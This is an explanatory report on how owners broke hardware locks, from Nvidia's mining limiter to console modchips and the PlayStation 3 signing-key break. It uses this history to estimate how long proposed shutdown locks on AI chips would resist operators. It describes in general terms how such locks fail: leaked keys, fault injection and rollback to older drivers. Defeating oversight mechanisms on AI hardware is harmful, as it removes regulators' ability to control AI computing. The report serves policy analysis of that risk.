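# How owners defeated manufacturers' hardware locks, and what that implies for shutdown locks on AI chips

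## What a hardware lock is and how its strength can be measured

A hardware lock is a restriction that a manufacturer builds into a product's chips, firmware or software and does not intend the owner to remove. For example, Nvidia sold graphics cards with a lock that slowed cryptocurrency mining. Game consoles block unapproved games, some tractor repairs need software that only dealers have, and diesel trucks cut engine power when the pollution controls stop working. Owners have defeated many of these locks, some within weeks, though the lock on Microsoft's Xbox One console lasted over twelve years.

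This history matters for AI policy because several researchers want to put a far more drastic lock into the chips that train and run AI systems. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes one version, in which a chip stops computing unless a regulator keeps issuing it new licences. Nobody has yet attacked such a lock in the field, so the best evidence on how long it would last comes from attacks on other hardware locks.

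### The operator as adversary

Most computer security defends against remote attackers, who start with very little access, perhaps only a login page, to a machine the defender controls. A hardware lock has to work against the operator, meaning whoever physically holds and runs the locked device, whether or not they own it. Specialists call this adversary the "man at the end". *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker with full control of the system, who can take the software apart, simulate it and alter it at leisure. According to the paper, practical software protections aim to delay such an attack and make it unprofitable, not to stop it completely. A lock rooted in the chip's hardware gives the defender more means of protection, but the operator still has these advantages.

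Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, notes that hardly any of the real attacks on smartcards used inside information, and that most began with a card bought at retail. The same chapter describes security modules that banks keep in guarded computer rooms, with the electronics set in a block of epoxy. A competent attacker can defeat the epoxy with even a short time alone with the module. The owner of a console or a tractor has years alone with it and can also buy spares. Many techniques for examining a chip destroy it, but an owner with spares can use what they learn from the ruined units to open another.

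Many firms that rely on tamper-resistant chips also give customers a motive to defeat the lock, because their business models, in Anderson's phrase, "make their customers the enemy". Customers gain if they can remove the restriction, in some cases they have a legal right to try, and they may feel a moral duty to try if the lock shortens a product's life.

### What happens when a locked device starts

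Most modern locks depend on control over firmware, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power is off. If operators could load any firmware they liked, they could load a version without the restriction. Manufacturers prevent this by signing their code, which means attaching a cryptographic signature that proves they approved it. The manufacturer makes the signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and the device checks it with a matching public key that cannot be used to produce signatures.

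Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the usual sequence on an iPhone. When the phone powers on, its processor runs a small program called the Boot ROM. Apple fixes this program in the chip during fabrication, and nobody can rewrite it. The Boot ROM uses Apple's public key to check the signature on the next program, the bootloader, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the owner has changed even one instruction in the kernel, the signature no longer matches and the phone enters recovery mode instead of starting.

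In secure boot, each stage of the boot process checks the signature of the next before running it. Nothing checks the first stage, called the root of trust, and every later security check depends on this part of the chip being correct.

Current AI chips start up this way. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a dedicated security processor inside Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips that starts from unchangeable memory and verifies the firmware that follows. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, state that the chips run only firmware signed by Nvidia. The paper also describes a "confidential computing" mode, which hides a customer's data from whoever runs the data centre. Like a hardware lock, this mode has to resist a party that possesses the machine, but Nvidia says it does not defend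 against "sophisticated physical attacks".

### How locks fail

Hardware locks most often fail because the manufacturer made a mistake. Anderson recounts that early satellite-television companies gave each new subscriber a card that opened every channel, then broadcast messages cancelling the channels the customer had not paid for. Customers fitted a device that discarded those messages. Microsoft made a different mistake with the first Xbox. According to *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, the company sent a secret key unencrypted between two chips because it assumed amateurs could not read such a fast connection.

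An attacker with a leaked signing key does not need to find a flaw, because the device will accept any code signed with that key as genuine. According to an account quoted in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024), someone published a private key in December 2022 that secure boot relied on in more than 200 computer models from Acer, Dell, Intel and others. The security firm Binarly (2024) found that hundreds of devices relied on test keys from a firmware supplier, which had probably provided them only as examples. Secure boot on those machines protects owners rather than restricting them, but a lock that restricted owners would have failed in the same way. A manufacturer's service software can also leak, and anyone who obtains it can then use it as a dealer would.

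Software flaws are errors in code that the manufacturer has properly signed. Secure boot does not protect against them, because a signature shows who approved a program, not whether the program is sound. The manufacturer can issue a corrected version, but it helps only if devices install it and then block any return to the older one. Petrie points out that attackers can exploit a single faulty release indefinitely on chips that are never updated past it.

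Disguise works only against locks that block one activity and allow others. Nvidia's mining limit had to distinguish mining from other heavy computation, so a miner could try to disguise mining as other work. Petrie expects a licence check on AI chips to be simpler to build because it depends only on whether the chip has a valid licence, not on the kind of work it is doing.

Operators can also replace the component that contains the restriction, or the evidence the restriction relies on, with one that behaves differently, if the main processor does not authenticate that component. Owners of the first Xbox did this with modified start-up memory.

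Fault injection means disturbing a chip electrically or physically so that it makes an error in a security check. Attackers used it on the Xbox 360 to make a comparison of the actual software with the expected software show a match when the two differed. In 2026, a voltage attack defeated the Xbox One's lock, which had held for a long time.

These methods differ greatly in cost. Harrison and colleagues estimate that the features on a circuit board are a hundred to a million times the size of those inside a chip, so working on the board requires far cheaper equipment and less reverse engineering. Designers therefore try to make the silicon the only way in. Attacking the silicon is expensive, though less so than it sounds. Anderson reports that Chinese laboratories charge about 30 cents to reconstruct each logic gate, or roughly $30,000 for a typical smartcard of 100,000 gates. This price can't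 be applied directly to a processor with billions of transistors.

Attackers often don't need to defeat a lock's physical protection. Anderson's group spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the IBM 4758, a security module certified to the highest US government level, and never found a way through its hardware. They extracted keys by sending it a series of permitted commands that its banking software handled badly. Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that sound design and careful implementation could have prevented most of them. This evidence is grounds for optimism if it suggests that a careful manufacturer can build a strong lock, or for pessimism because experienced manufacturers with money at stake kept making mistakes.

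### When one break covers every unit

Mass-produced devices of the same design share the same design flaws. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, compares two kinds of door lock. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock must be picked separately. A design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can let one skilled person make a card that opens every door, then pass the method to people with no skill. He calls this a class break because it defeats a whole class of systems at once.

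In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in the iPhone's Boot ROM. TechSpot's *New iPhone bootROM exploit might lead to permanent jailbreak* put the number of exposed devices at millions, possibly hundreds of millions, from the iPhone 4s to the iPhone X. Apple could not repair them because nobody can rewrite a Boot ROM. This property makes it a good root of trust, but it also meant that only a new chip would remove the flaw. But Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) reported that nobody could use the exploit remotely, so an attacker needed physical access to each phone.

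A break spreads less far when every unit has a different key. Pay-television cards often shared one secret key, so anyone who extracted it could make counterfeit cards in quantity, whereas a thief who extracts the key from a bank card can steal from only one account. Physical labour also limits the spread, because some attacks need delicate work on every chip. Petrie argues that designers should worry most about attacks that scale cheaply to thousands of chips.

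Suppose finding a break costs *F* and applying it to each unit costs *c*. Opening *n* units then costs *F* + *nc*, or *F*/*n* + *c* per unit. In 2007 Anderson estimated that breaking a well-made security chip might take an attacker a year and more than a million dollars, with no certainty of success. Spread over 100,000 units, a million dollars comes to $10 each. At that scale the cost of finding the break hardly matters, and the fleet's protection depends on *c*. Unique keys and awkward physical work both raise *c*, while a shared key or a flaw that a program can exploit brings it close to zero.

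### Three measures of strength

Security evaluators already score the work of identifying an attack separately from the work of exploiting it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a scoring guide for certification, awards points to each for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment required, then adds the two scores. These scores describe an attack in a laboratory and do not predict what happens after a manufacturer has sold a million units. Specialists also disagree on how to test software protections. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (Schrittwieser, 2023) surveyed 571 papers and found no universally accepted method.

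Dates and counts provide cruder evidence for products already on the market. Time to first break runs from the day the product goes on sale to the first public demonstration that someone can defeat the lock on any unit. Time to a packaged tool runs from the same day to the release of a product or program that lets people without expertise repeat the break. Fleet share is the fraction of locked devices in use on which someone has defeated the lock.

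The three can differ widely. Suppose a manufacturer makes three models of irrigation pump, each locked to half its flow unless the farmer pays a yearly fee. It sells 100,000 of each on the same day, and all of them are still running five years later.

| Invented pump | First break | Packaged tool | Fleet share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 2 | None | 0.04% |
| B | Month 48 | Month 49 | 55% |
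| C | Month 1 | Month 3 | 3% |

A university laboratory breaks the lock on pump A almost immediately, but the method takes a specialist several days per pump, and only 40 pumps are ever unlocked. Nobody breaks pump B's lock for four years, until the manufacturer's signing key leaks. A month later any farmer can download a program that removes the limit, and most do. Pump C's lock is broken soonest, but an update in month 4 fixes the flaw before many farmers have heard of it. Pump B's lock is by far the strongest when measured by time to first break, but the weakest when measured by the share of the fleet unlocked.

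The right measure of a lock's strength depends on the lock's purpose. A manufacturer that uses the lock to collect fees can ignore the 40 unlocked units of pump A. But if one farmer owns all 40, the lock has failed completely on that farm, and no packaged tool was needed to defeat it.

Each number has its own weakness as evidence. Someone may break a lock privately years before the first public break. Fleet share is usually an estimate, because people who remove a lock illegally do not report it. Time to first break also depends on how many capable people want what the lock protects, so a lock may go unbroken for a long time only because nobody does. Anderson recalls that smartcards had no serious opponents while phone companies used them only as SIM cards, since a customer who hacked one would just be charging calls to their own account. Then in 1993 a British satellite broadcaster encrypted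 *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been receiving for years and which Germans could not legally buy. Computer science students looked for flaws, and Anderson says "everything got broken" by the late 1990s.

### The question about AI chips

An off-switch on an AI chip is a mechanism that can stop the chip from working without the operator's consent. It is unlikely to survive just because nobody cares to break it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that AI developers and governments may be "strongly motivated" to disable such controls, because covert evasion could bring large economic or military advantages. One such operator might hold thousands of identical chips and employ its own engineers. Some off-switches are designed with this threat in mind. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, proposes thousands of separate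 security blocks per chip. The history of older locks can help us estimate how long an off-switch would hold against such an operator, and how many of the operator's chips it would still control after the first break.

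## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

Nvidia sells graphics cards for computer games as well as AI chips. In February 2021 it began adding a lock to new gaming cards that limited them to about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia released three versions of the lock. The first failed within three weeks because of Nvidia's own mistake, the second failed in stages over a year, and the third lasted a few months at most.

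### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

In 2021 anyone with a suitable computer could earn ether, Ethereum's currency, by mining, which helped maintain the public record of transactions. Miners guessed at the answer to a numerical puzzle until one of them was right and earned a reward. They rated a graphics card by its hash rate, the number of guesses it made each second, usually given in millions (MH/s). Over time a miner's share of the rewards matched their share of all the guesses, so a card running at half speed earned half as much.

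By February 2021, a single RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card, could earn about $15 a day from mining. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, described professional miners who bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, while gamers found empty shelves. The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) reported that miners' total revenue from Ethereum reached a record that April.

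Nvidia said it wanted gaming cards to reach gamers. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced the limiter together with CMP, a separate line of mining cards with no display outputs, which made them useless for games. This also suited Nvidia's business, because miners would not be able to resell CMP cards to gamers. After the mining crash of 2018, miners had sold off large numbers of used gaming cards, which competed with Nvidia's new ones. Smith and Cutress pointed out that the limited resale market made CMP cards less attractive to miners, who counted on resale to recover part of what they spent.

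The lock therefore only had to make gaming cards a worse buy for miners than the alternatives, even if the cards could still mine. Nvidia left the lock off the RTX 3090 because the card's high price already made it less popular with miners.

### How the limiter recognised mining

Nvidia put the limiter in the driver, the software through which a computer's operating system controls the graphics card. According to Wuebbling's announcement, the driver detected specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and then cut the hash rate by around 50%. The algorithm is easy to detect because, unlike games and other heavy computing, it spends nearly all its time fetching data from random places in the card's memory. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, had not seen the limiter slow anything else. The driver also checked the width of the card's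 connection to the rest of the computer, since a gaming PC gives its card a wide connection and mining machines often attach many cards through narrow ones.

A lock that exists only in a driver is weak. Smith and Cutress warned that miners would need to alter just one driver, which every RTX 3060 could then use. But according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations director at Nvidia, wrote that the lock was "not just a driver thing". He said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the lock.

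Nvidia never published the details of how it protected the mining limit. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) described the protection as a set of signature checks like those in secure boot, so the card would reject any driver that a miner had edited.

### Driver 470.05

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021 at a list price of $329. In the second week of March, Nvidia released test driver 470.05 to software developers and to members of the public testing early versions of Windows. The driver lacked most of the limiter. Early reports said that miners' bypass also needed special firmware, but the German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase found that the driver alone was enough to bypass the limiter, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia confirms it released a beta driver*. By 16 March, 19 days after the launch, Nvidia had admitted that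 the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and had withdrawn it.

The handshake worked as designed: it checked that Nvidia had signed the driver, which it had. Miners spent nothing to find this way around the limit and needed no skill to use it.

Withdrawing the driver had little effect, because copies were already circulating. Smith noted that 470.05 had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. Every earlier Nvidia driver that ran the RTX 3060 had included the limiter, so until this release miners had no older version to return to. In May 2022, nearly fourteen months later, the *Changelog* (2022) of Kryptex, a popular mining app, still advised owners of the original RTX 3060 to keep using 470.05.

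The driver most helped hobbyists with one or two cards in an ordinary PC. It ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and the check on the card's connection still worked, which hindered machines with many cards. The developer of the mining program lolMiner later published a Linux release that let larger operators run several of these cards in one machine at about three quarters of full speed.

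### What half speed cost a miner

Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* measured the same RTX 3060 mining at just under 22 MH/s with the limiter and just under 42 MH/s after the driver change removed it. The site put the payout for 50 MH/s at $5.70 a day in mid-March 2021, when one ether cost roughly $1,800. At that rate, the 20 MH/s lost to the limiter was worth $2.28 a day. A farm with 1,000 such cards would have lost $2,280 a day, or about $830,000 over a year if the payout had stayed the same.

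The table uses that payout to calculate daily revenue at three speeds. The middle row is for a card running at 70% of full speed, which miners reached later in 2021 on other locked cards. The last column is the $329 list price divided by daily revenue.

| Speed of an RTX 3060 | Revenue per card per day | Revenue of 1,000 cards per day | Days to earn back $329 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, 22 MH/s | $2.51 | $2,510 | 131 |
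| 70% of full speed, 29.4 MH/s | $3.35 | $3,350 | 98 |
| Full speed, 42 MH/s | $4.79 | $4,790 | 69 |

These figures leave out electricity, which would change them only slightly. Legit Reviews put its cost at about 35 cents a day for a card running at 50 MH/s, and a locked card used nearly as much power as an unlocked one. Shop prices matter more, because many cards sold for far more than the list price during the shortage, so real payback times were longer.

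Even so, a locked card bought at list price would have paid for itself in under five months. The limiter only reduced the profit from mining, and recovering even part of the lost speed was worthwhile. Moving from the locked speed to 70% raised a card's revenue by a third, and the miner only had to install a different program. On the 1,000-card farm, that meant an extra $840 or so a day.

### The revised cards and the first 70%

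Nvidia could not repair the RTX 3060s it had already sold, so it revised the card and began shipping the new version in mid-May 2021. Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would follow in late May with the same limit and a label reading "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. The label distinguished them from cards of the same name that Nvidia had been selling without a limiter since the previous autumn.

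New firmware on these cards did not work with drivers older than a set release, which blocked the drivers that had no limiter. Version 2 also reacted faster. The original RTX 3060 began mining at about 40 MH/s and then slowed down, but testers found the revised card ran at about 21 MH/s from the start, according to TechPowerUp.

On 15 August 2021 the developers of NBMiner, a free mining program, released an update that recovered about 70% of full speed on the LHR cards. Liu reported in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance on Ampere LHR* that an RTX 3060 Ti could reach up to 41 MH/s, against about 60 without a limiter. According to NBMiner's release notes, users chose a target share of full speed, and higher targets were more likely to trigger the limiter and lose them most of their speed. The program seems to have left the lock in place and mined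 slowly enough to avoid triggering it. Unlike the 470.05 driver, the update worked on Linux from the first day.

Sources differ on who first partly bypassed the limit. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) called NBMiner the first public program to improve mining on LHR cards, but added that private groups had already claimed to have workarounds. Nine months later, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* credited a rival company, NiceHash, with reaching 70% in August 2021, while KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs* placed NiceHash only "amongst the first". lolMiner had earlier restored three quarters of the RTX 3060's mining performance, but against version 1 of the limit. NBMiner has the best-documented claim to the first public break of version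 2, though someone may well have been mining privately at 70% of full speed before August.

GMiner's developers soon followed with a partial unlock, announced on 11 September. A version of T-Rex released on 7 October mined Ethereum at the reduced rate and used the idle part of the card to mine a second currency. This worked because the limiter acted on Ethereum's algorithm and left most other currencies alone. The mining pool 2Miners described T-Rex as the first program to do this on LHR cards. Nvidia could hardly have stopped it without slowing down other computations that it wanted its customers to be able to run.

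The full unlock came in May 2022, five months after Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that miners would not be able to unlock the cards completely. Her reason was that LHR cards worked only with Nvidia's own gaming drivers, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021).

### Theft, fake unlockers and the full unlock

In late February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including the source code of its drivers and firmware. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022) reported that the group demanded the removal of the limiter from Nvidia's cards instead of money. Lapsus$ was also trying to sell what it described as a complete bypass, which it told prospective buyers would mean "big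 money for any miner developer", according to Digital Trends. Nvidia did not give in. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* later reported that police appeared to have arrested the group's members, several of them apparently teenagers, before they could publish the bypass.

About a week before the theft became public, someone released a tool that was advertised as restoring full speed but installed malware. Miners had good reason to want such a tool, and fraudsters exploited that. Because of fakes like this one, it is risky to date the breaking of a lock from an announcement alone.

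On 7 May 2022, NiceHash announced that its software could run most LHR cards at full speed, and outside testers confirmed this within days. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* measured an RTX 3080 Ti at 77 MH/s with the limiter and at 108 to 110 MH/s without it. The software ran only on Windows and did not work on the RTX 3050 or a new RTX 3080 with 12 GB of memory, which had version 3 of the lock.

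NiceHash kept its method secret, presumably to stop rivals from copying it, but the first rival unlock came a day after its own. The log of Kryptex's app, which offers several companies' mining programs, records full unlocks from NBMiner on 8 May, T-Rex on 11 May and GMiner on 12 May. NBMiner's version also worked on Linux, so the industrial farms had it almost at once. The rivals may have reverse-engineered NiceHash's program, or several teams may already have been close to an unlock. The stolen source code is another obvious possibility, since the theft had happened only ten weeks before, but the timing alone can't establish a connection.

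Within another ten days, mining software could run cards with version 3 of the limiter at 90% of full speed. *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (Tom's Hardware, 2022) covered NiceHash's release, but NiceHash was not first this time. Kryptex had added 90% unlocks from GMiner and NBMiner by 17 May, and a reader commented under the article that NBMiner's had been out for over a week.

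Nvidia responded with new drivers on which the unlock failed. NBMiner's *Releases* warned users not to install them. A gamer needs new drivers to run new games well, but a machine that only mines can stay on an old driver for as long as it makes money.

| Version of the lock | On sale | Partial recovery | Full or nearly full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: original RTX 3060 | 25 February 2021 | – | By 16 March 2021 (19 days) |
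| 2: revised RTX 3060, and LHR versions of the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 | Mid to late May 2021 | About 70% on 15 August 2021 (11 to 13 weeks) | 100% on 7 May 2022 (just under a year) |
| 3: RTX 3050 and 3080 12 GB | Early 2022 | – | 90% by 17 May 2022 (at most four and a half months) |

Each of these breaks reached the public as a file that anyone could download and run, so the time to first break was also the time to a packaged tool. Unlocking each additional card then cost almost nothing.

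### How the motive ended

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which people who put up ether as a deposit confirm transactions. The change, known as the Merge, meant that Ethereum needed hardly any computing power. Miners could still earn other currencies, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reported that none was profitable enough to take Ethereum's place. The magazine ran an RTX 3080 Ti at full speed and mined Ethereum Classic, an offshoot with a nearly identical algorithm, at just over 103 MH/s. It estimated that a miner would need some 600 MH/s from about the same electricity to come close to breaking even.

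In October Nvidia released a driver that no longer contained the limiter. Nvidia didn't mention the change in its release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), and card owners found out by testing.

Miners had known for years that the Merge would end Ethereum mining, though its date kept slipping. Anyone trying to unlock the cards was working against that deadline, and Nvidia's lock only had to last until then. Demand for AI computing has no such end date, so the maker of a lock on AI chips could not count on the motive for breaking it to disappear.

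### Did the limiter succeed by buying a year?

A defender of the limiter could argue that delaying miners was enough. Nobody publicly restored full speed on the version 2 cards for nearly a year, and by then mining had lost most of its profit. Ether had fallen to half its peak price. Tom's Hardware estimated that an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day in May 2022 and would need almost a year to earn back its price. The Merge came sixteen months after version 2 cards first went on sale, and miners had a public full unlock for only the last four of those months.

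That argument assumes the lock was fully effective all year. Version 2 cost miners half their Ethereum revenue for about three months and, after NBMiner's update, about 30% for the next nine. The average loss over the year was roughly 35%, assuming a steady payout and miners who updated promptly. Miners who used T-Rex to mine a second currency lost less.

A cut of that size could still have sent cards to gamers if it had persuaded miners to buy something else. But the miners who spoke to PCMag in January 2022 bought LHR cards anyway. As Notebookcheck's *Crypto miners reveal Nvidia's LHR solution to get GeForce RTX 30 series* summarised, cards of every kind were scarce, and a fast card with a limiter could earn more than a slow card without one. One of the miners, Blake Teeter of Colorado, owned about 95 cards, some of them LHR models, and made $4,500 a month. He called the limiter "pointless".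 NiceHash, which made its money from miners and was not a neutral source, told PCMag that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all". A handful of interviews can't show what miners did as a group, and these would have missed anyone whom the limiter had put off mining.

Nvidia's accounts offer a better test of whether the limiter drove miners away from gaming cards. If it had, many of them should have turned to the CMP cards Nvidia had designed for them. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* (2021) gives CMP revenue of $266 million for the quarter that ended on 1 August 2021. The company had forecast $400 million, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion*. CMP revenue fell to $105 million in the next quarter. The second-quarter shortfall is stronger evidence that the limiter did little to move miners to CMP cards,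 because version 2 had no public break until NBMiner's update two weeks after the quarter ended. But demand for all mining hardware may have been weak, because ether had dropped sharply in May and several governments were banning mining.

According to the same accounts, LHR cards made up over 80% of the gaming cards of that generation that Nvidia shipped in the quarter. TechSpot took this as a sign that most had gone to gamers, but miners could buy LHR cards as easily as anyone else. Kress said in December that Nvidia did not know what share of its gaming cards went to miners. Without that number, nobody can work out what share of all cards were unlocked. That share would also be a poor measure of how well the lock worked, because most owners played games and had no reason to unlock their cards. It might have been small even if every miner had defeated the lock.

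The limiter probably made mining somewhat less profitable for a year, and it may have left some cards in stores that miners would otherwise have bought. But it delayed miners' access only to the last 30% of a card's speed, and they were making money without that 30%.

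## Modchips and the game consoles that fell, from PlayStation to Switch

Nvidia's mining limit slowed mining on its graphics cards but did not stop it. Game consoles have a stricter lock that blocks any software the manufacturer has not approved. Hobbyists and commercial hackers broke most of these locks within about a year. The PlayStation 3's lasted almost four years, and people still disagree about why.

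### What a console lock protects

Console makers earn little or nothing on the machine and sometimes sell it at a loss. According to Schaefer's *Modchips*, they make their money from licences sold to outside game developers, and from accessories and online services. A customer who buys the console but never buys a licensed game may cost the company money.

In *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, Michael Steil (2005), a programmer who helped bring the free operating system Linux to the first Xbox, lists three things Microsoft wanted to prevent. It wanted to stop buyers from installing Linux and using the subsidised console as a cheap PC, programmers from publishing unlicensed software (including hobby programs, known as homebrew), and players from running copied games. Microsoft tried to prevent all three with a single rule that the console would run only software Microsoft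 had approved, and only from its original disc.

### The first PlayStation

Sony's lock on the first PlayStation was simpler. Each game disc carried an access code, and a chip in the console refused to start a disc without it. The High Court of Australia explained in *Eddy Stevens v Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment* (2005) that copied discs lacked the code because home CD recorders could not reproduce it. The code also identified the region where Sony had sold the game, so a Japanese disc would not start on an American console.

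A modchip is a small chip wired into a console to override its lock. On the PlayStation, it supplied the code the console checked for, whatever disc was in the drive. Hackaday's *The Long Afterlife of the Console Modchip* (2026) starts the story in 1996 and says that an engineer who could solder got many free pints for fitting them.

Many early modchip customers wanted to play games that Sony's partners sold only in Japan. But Sony used the same code to block imports and copies, so a chip fitted for imports also let copied games run. Copying had looked like a remote threat while CD recorders were expensive, but then their price fell. Sony made some later games check for a modchip that was still sending the code after start-up. According to Hackaday's *How the Sony PlayStation Was Hacked* (2018), modchip makers responded with chips that stopped sending the code once the game had started. Sony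 had no good countermeasure, though by then the console was old and only dedicated players bothered to fit one of these chips.

### Steil's table

*Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard* (Steil and Domke, 2007), a talk given at a hackers' congress on 28 December 2007, explained how Felix Domke had broken the Xbox 360. Steil's part of the talk included a table of twelve locked devices, showing how long each took to break and why someone had attacked it. *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) updated the table. These are the game consoles from the updated table, with their protections described in simplified terms.

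| Console | Protections | Time to first break | Attackers' aim | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | Unknown | Unknown | Piracy | – |
| GameCube | Encrypted start-up | 12 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox | Encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | Piracy |
| Nintendo DS | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| PlayStation Portable (PSP) | Signed start-up and programs | 2 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
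| Xbox 360 | As Xbox, plus encrypted programs and memory, hypervisor, one-time fuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | Leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | Encrypted and signed start-up and programs, hypervisor, one-time fuses, isolated processor core | 4 years ("not yet" in 2007) | Piracy, homebrew | – |
| Wii | Encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |

A hypervisor is a layer of software beneath the operating system that keeps control of the hardware. Steil also listed Apple products, three of which were hacked faster than any of the consoles: the Apple TV in two weeks, the iPhone in 11 days and the iPad in one day.

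The table began as a conference slide by Steil, who had taken part in the attacks. He gave a rounded figure for each device, with no dates or sources for the breaks, and the figure for the iPhone changed from one month in 2007 to 11 days in 2010. The numbers are best read as an insider's estimates.

Steil saw a "pretty clear" correlation between the quality of a lock and how long it lasted. The table supports this only loosely. Both consoles with a hypervisor lasted at least a year, but so did the GameCube, for which Steil listed only encrypted start-up. The Wii, with the same entry, lasted a month. Steil explained that the GameCube came out alongside the more powerful Xbox, and hackers neglected it until they had finished with the Xbox. That is plausible, but it means the times reflect hackers' attention as well as the strength of the locks.

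The most important omission from Steil's table is a separate break of the Xbox 360's disc drive. In 2006 attackers altered the drive's firmware so that the console accepted copied discs. The processor still ran only signed code, but copied games passed that check because they carry the same signature as the originals. When a reader complained about the omission in the comments under Steil's post, Domke replied that the drive was a different target from the lock on homebrew and suggested giving it its own row. Steil's 12 months is therefore the time it took to run unapproved software on an Xbox 360. People were playing copied games sooner than that, which was probably the more expensive failure for a company that depends on game sales.

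### How the PlayStation 3 lost Linux and then its lock

The PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006 with a feature called OtherOS, which let any owner install Linux. Sony sponsored the work of adapting Linux to the console. The hypervisor kept Linux away from some of the hardware, but hobbyists could run their own programs without defeating the console's lock. Nobody publicly defeated it for more than three years.

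In September 2009 Sony began shipping a slimmer model without OtherOS. George Hotz, who had already worked on breaking the iPhone, got control of the PlayStation 3's hypervisor in January 2010. Starting from Linux on an older console, he injected faults into the memory. The attack exposed the hypervisor's code but did not give other owners a way to run unapproved software.

Sony then released an update in April 2010 that removed OtherOS, and with it Linux, from older consoles. Owners who refused the update lost access to online features. Some owners brought a class action in the United States, and Amazon reportedly gave partial refunds, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*.

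In August an Australian company announced PSJailbreak, a device that plugged into the console's USB port and exploited a software flaw. It let owners run homebrew and copied games. The first working break and the first packaged tool thus arrived together, and imitations soon followed. Sony fixed the flaw with an update, but attackers obtained the keys to the console's service mode and a leaked Sony service program, and used both to return updated consoles to the older, vulnerable software.

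The worst damage came in December, when the hacking group fail0verflow spoke at the same annual congress. Their slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), showed that Sony had made an elementary mistake in signing its code. Sony's type of signature combines the private key with a second secret number, which has to be random and different every time. Each signature is in effect an equation with two unknowns, the key and the number. A new signature normally doesn't help an attacker, because it adds a new unknown. But Sony had used the same number each time, so two signatures gave two equations with the same two unknowns, and anyone who noticed could solve for the key.

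With the key, nobody needed to do careful work on each console. Sony could not simply replace the key, because consoles would then reject games that people already owned. GamesIndustry.biz considered whether Sony could give consoles a list of older programs to accept, but concluded that attackers could edit the list.

PSJailbreak appeared about three years and nine months after the PlayStation 3's launch, which Steil rounded up to four years. bushing and colleagues preferred to count from when Sony closed the console to Linux, which gave 12 months. By that count, the PlayStation 3 had done no better than the Xbox 360. The longer figure is how long the product went unbroken, but the 12-month figure is closer to a measure of the lock's strength if few capable people attacked it while they could still run Linux.

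### Hobbyists or pirates?

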